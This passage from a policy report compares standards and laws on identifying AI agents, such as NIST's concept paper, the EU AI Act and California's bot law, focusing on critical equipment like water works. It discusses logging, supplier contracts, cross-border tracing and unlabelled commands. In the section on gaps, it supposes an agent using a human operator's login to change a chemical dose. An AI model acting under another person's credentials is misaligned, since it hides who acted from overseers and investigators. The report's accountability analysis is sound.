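The FIDO Alliance has a working group on agents, and the IETF has adopted drafts on authorization for agents and on signed web requests. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, runs a community group on identity for AI and published a paper in October 2025 on what existing login standards can and can't do for agents. Many of the people doing this work come from companies that sell AI, cloud computing and login services, so it has focused mostly on web and office software.

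None of these bodies can require a plant to identify its AI agents. Their standards become compulsory only when a law, an insurer or a contract adopts them, which can take years. A regulator writing a requirement today would have to choose between citing an unfinished format and giving a general instruction such as "keep agents' credentials separate from people's".

### The measures compared

| Measure | Who must be identified | To whom | Binding? | Physical infrastructure? |
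|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' proposal | The agent instance; its user in high-stakes settings | The service it uses, and investigators | No, a research proposal | Yes, as an example of a high-stakes setting |
| NIST concept paper | The agent, linked to a human where one gave authority | The organisation that runs it | No, a draft | Not among the suggested uses |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | No | No specific programme |
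| Agencies' guidance of December 2025 and May 2026 | The agent, separately from people | The organisation that runs it | No | Yes, in the December guidance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Nobody in particular; the system must keep logs | The user of the system, and regulators on request | Yes, with the start date under revision | Yes, for safety components |
| Singapore's framework | The agent, and the person or department responsible | The organisation that runs it | No | Not specifically |
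| China's identity system | The person or organisation behind the agent | A legal authority, through two agencies | No, registration is voluntary | Not specifically |
| California's bot law | The bot | People it tries to influence | Yes | No |
| OpenID Foundation, IETF and FIDO Alliance | The agent, its user or both, depending on the standard | The receiving service | No | Not specifically |

### What the proposals leave out

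None of the binding measures in the table requires a water works to record whether a person or an agent sent a command. The EU's rules come closest, but they would produce a log for the AI system without changing the operators' log. If the agent used operator 17's login, the works could comply with the logging duty even though one log showed that the agent changed the dose and the other showed that operator 17 did.

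A short law could usefully require the owner of critical equipment to keep agents' credentials separate from people's wherever either can change that equipment, and to store the records where the agents can't alter them. This would avoid a worldwide register of agents and reveal nothing to outsiders about the household or the shopper. It would not detect an agent that someone had secretly given an operator's token, but handing over the token would be a clear breach by an identifiable organisation.

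The official proposals give too little attention to outside suppliers. NIST plans to begin with agents that an organisation controls, but a small plant may get its only agent from a supplier that also runs the model and keeps the logs. The plant's contract could require the supplier to identify the agent, report changes to it and hand over the logs after an incident. A plant without a lawyer would need someone else to draft that clause, and a regulator or trade association could write one for all plants to use.

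Contracts cannot solve the problem of tracing agents that work across borders. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse to trace agents for countries without them, and that the market for agents will split as a result. If a supplier registered its agent in one country and sold it to a plant in another, investigators might have a valid credential but no way to find out whose it was.

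The proposals also barely address what equipment should do when a command has no label. A web shop that turns away an unidentified agent may lose a sale, but a works that rejects an unlabelled command could block an urgent dose. A rule for physical equipment would therefore have to exempt the manual controls and the emergency account, and require the works to find out afterwards who had used them.
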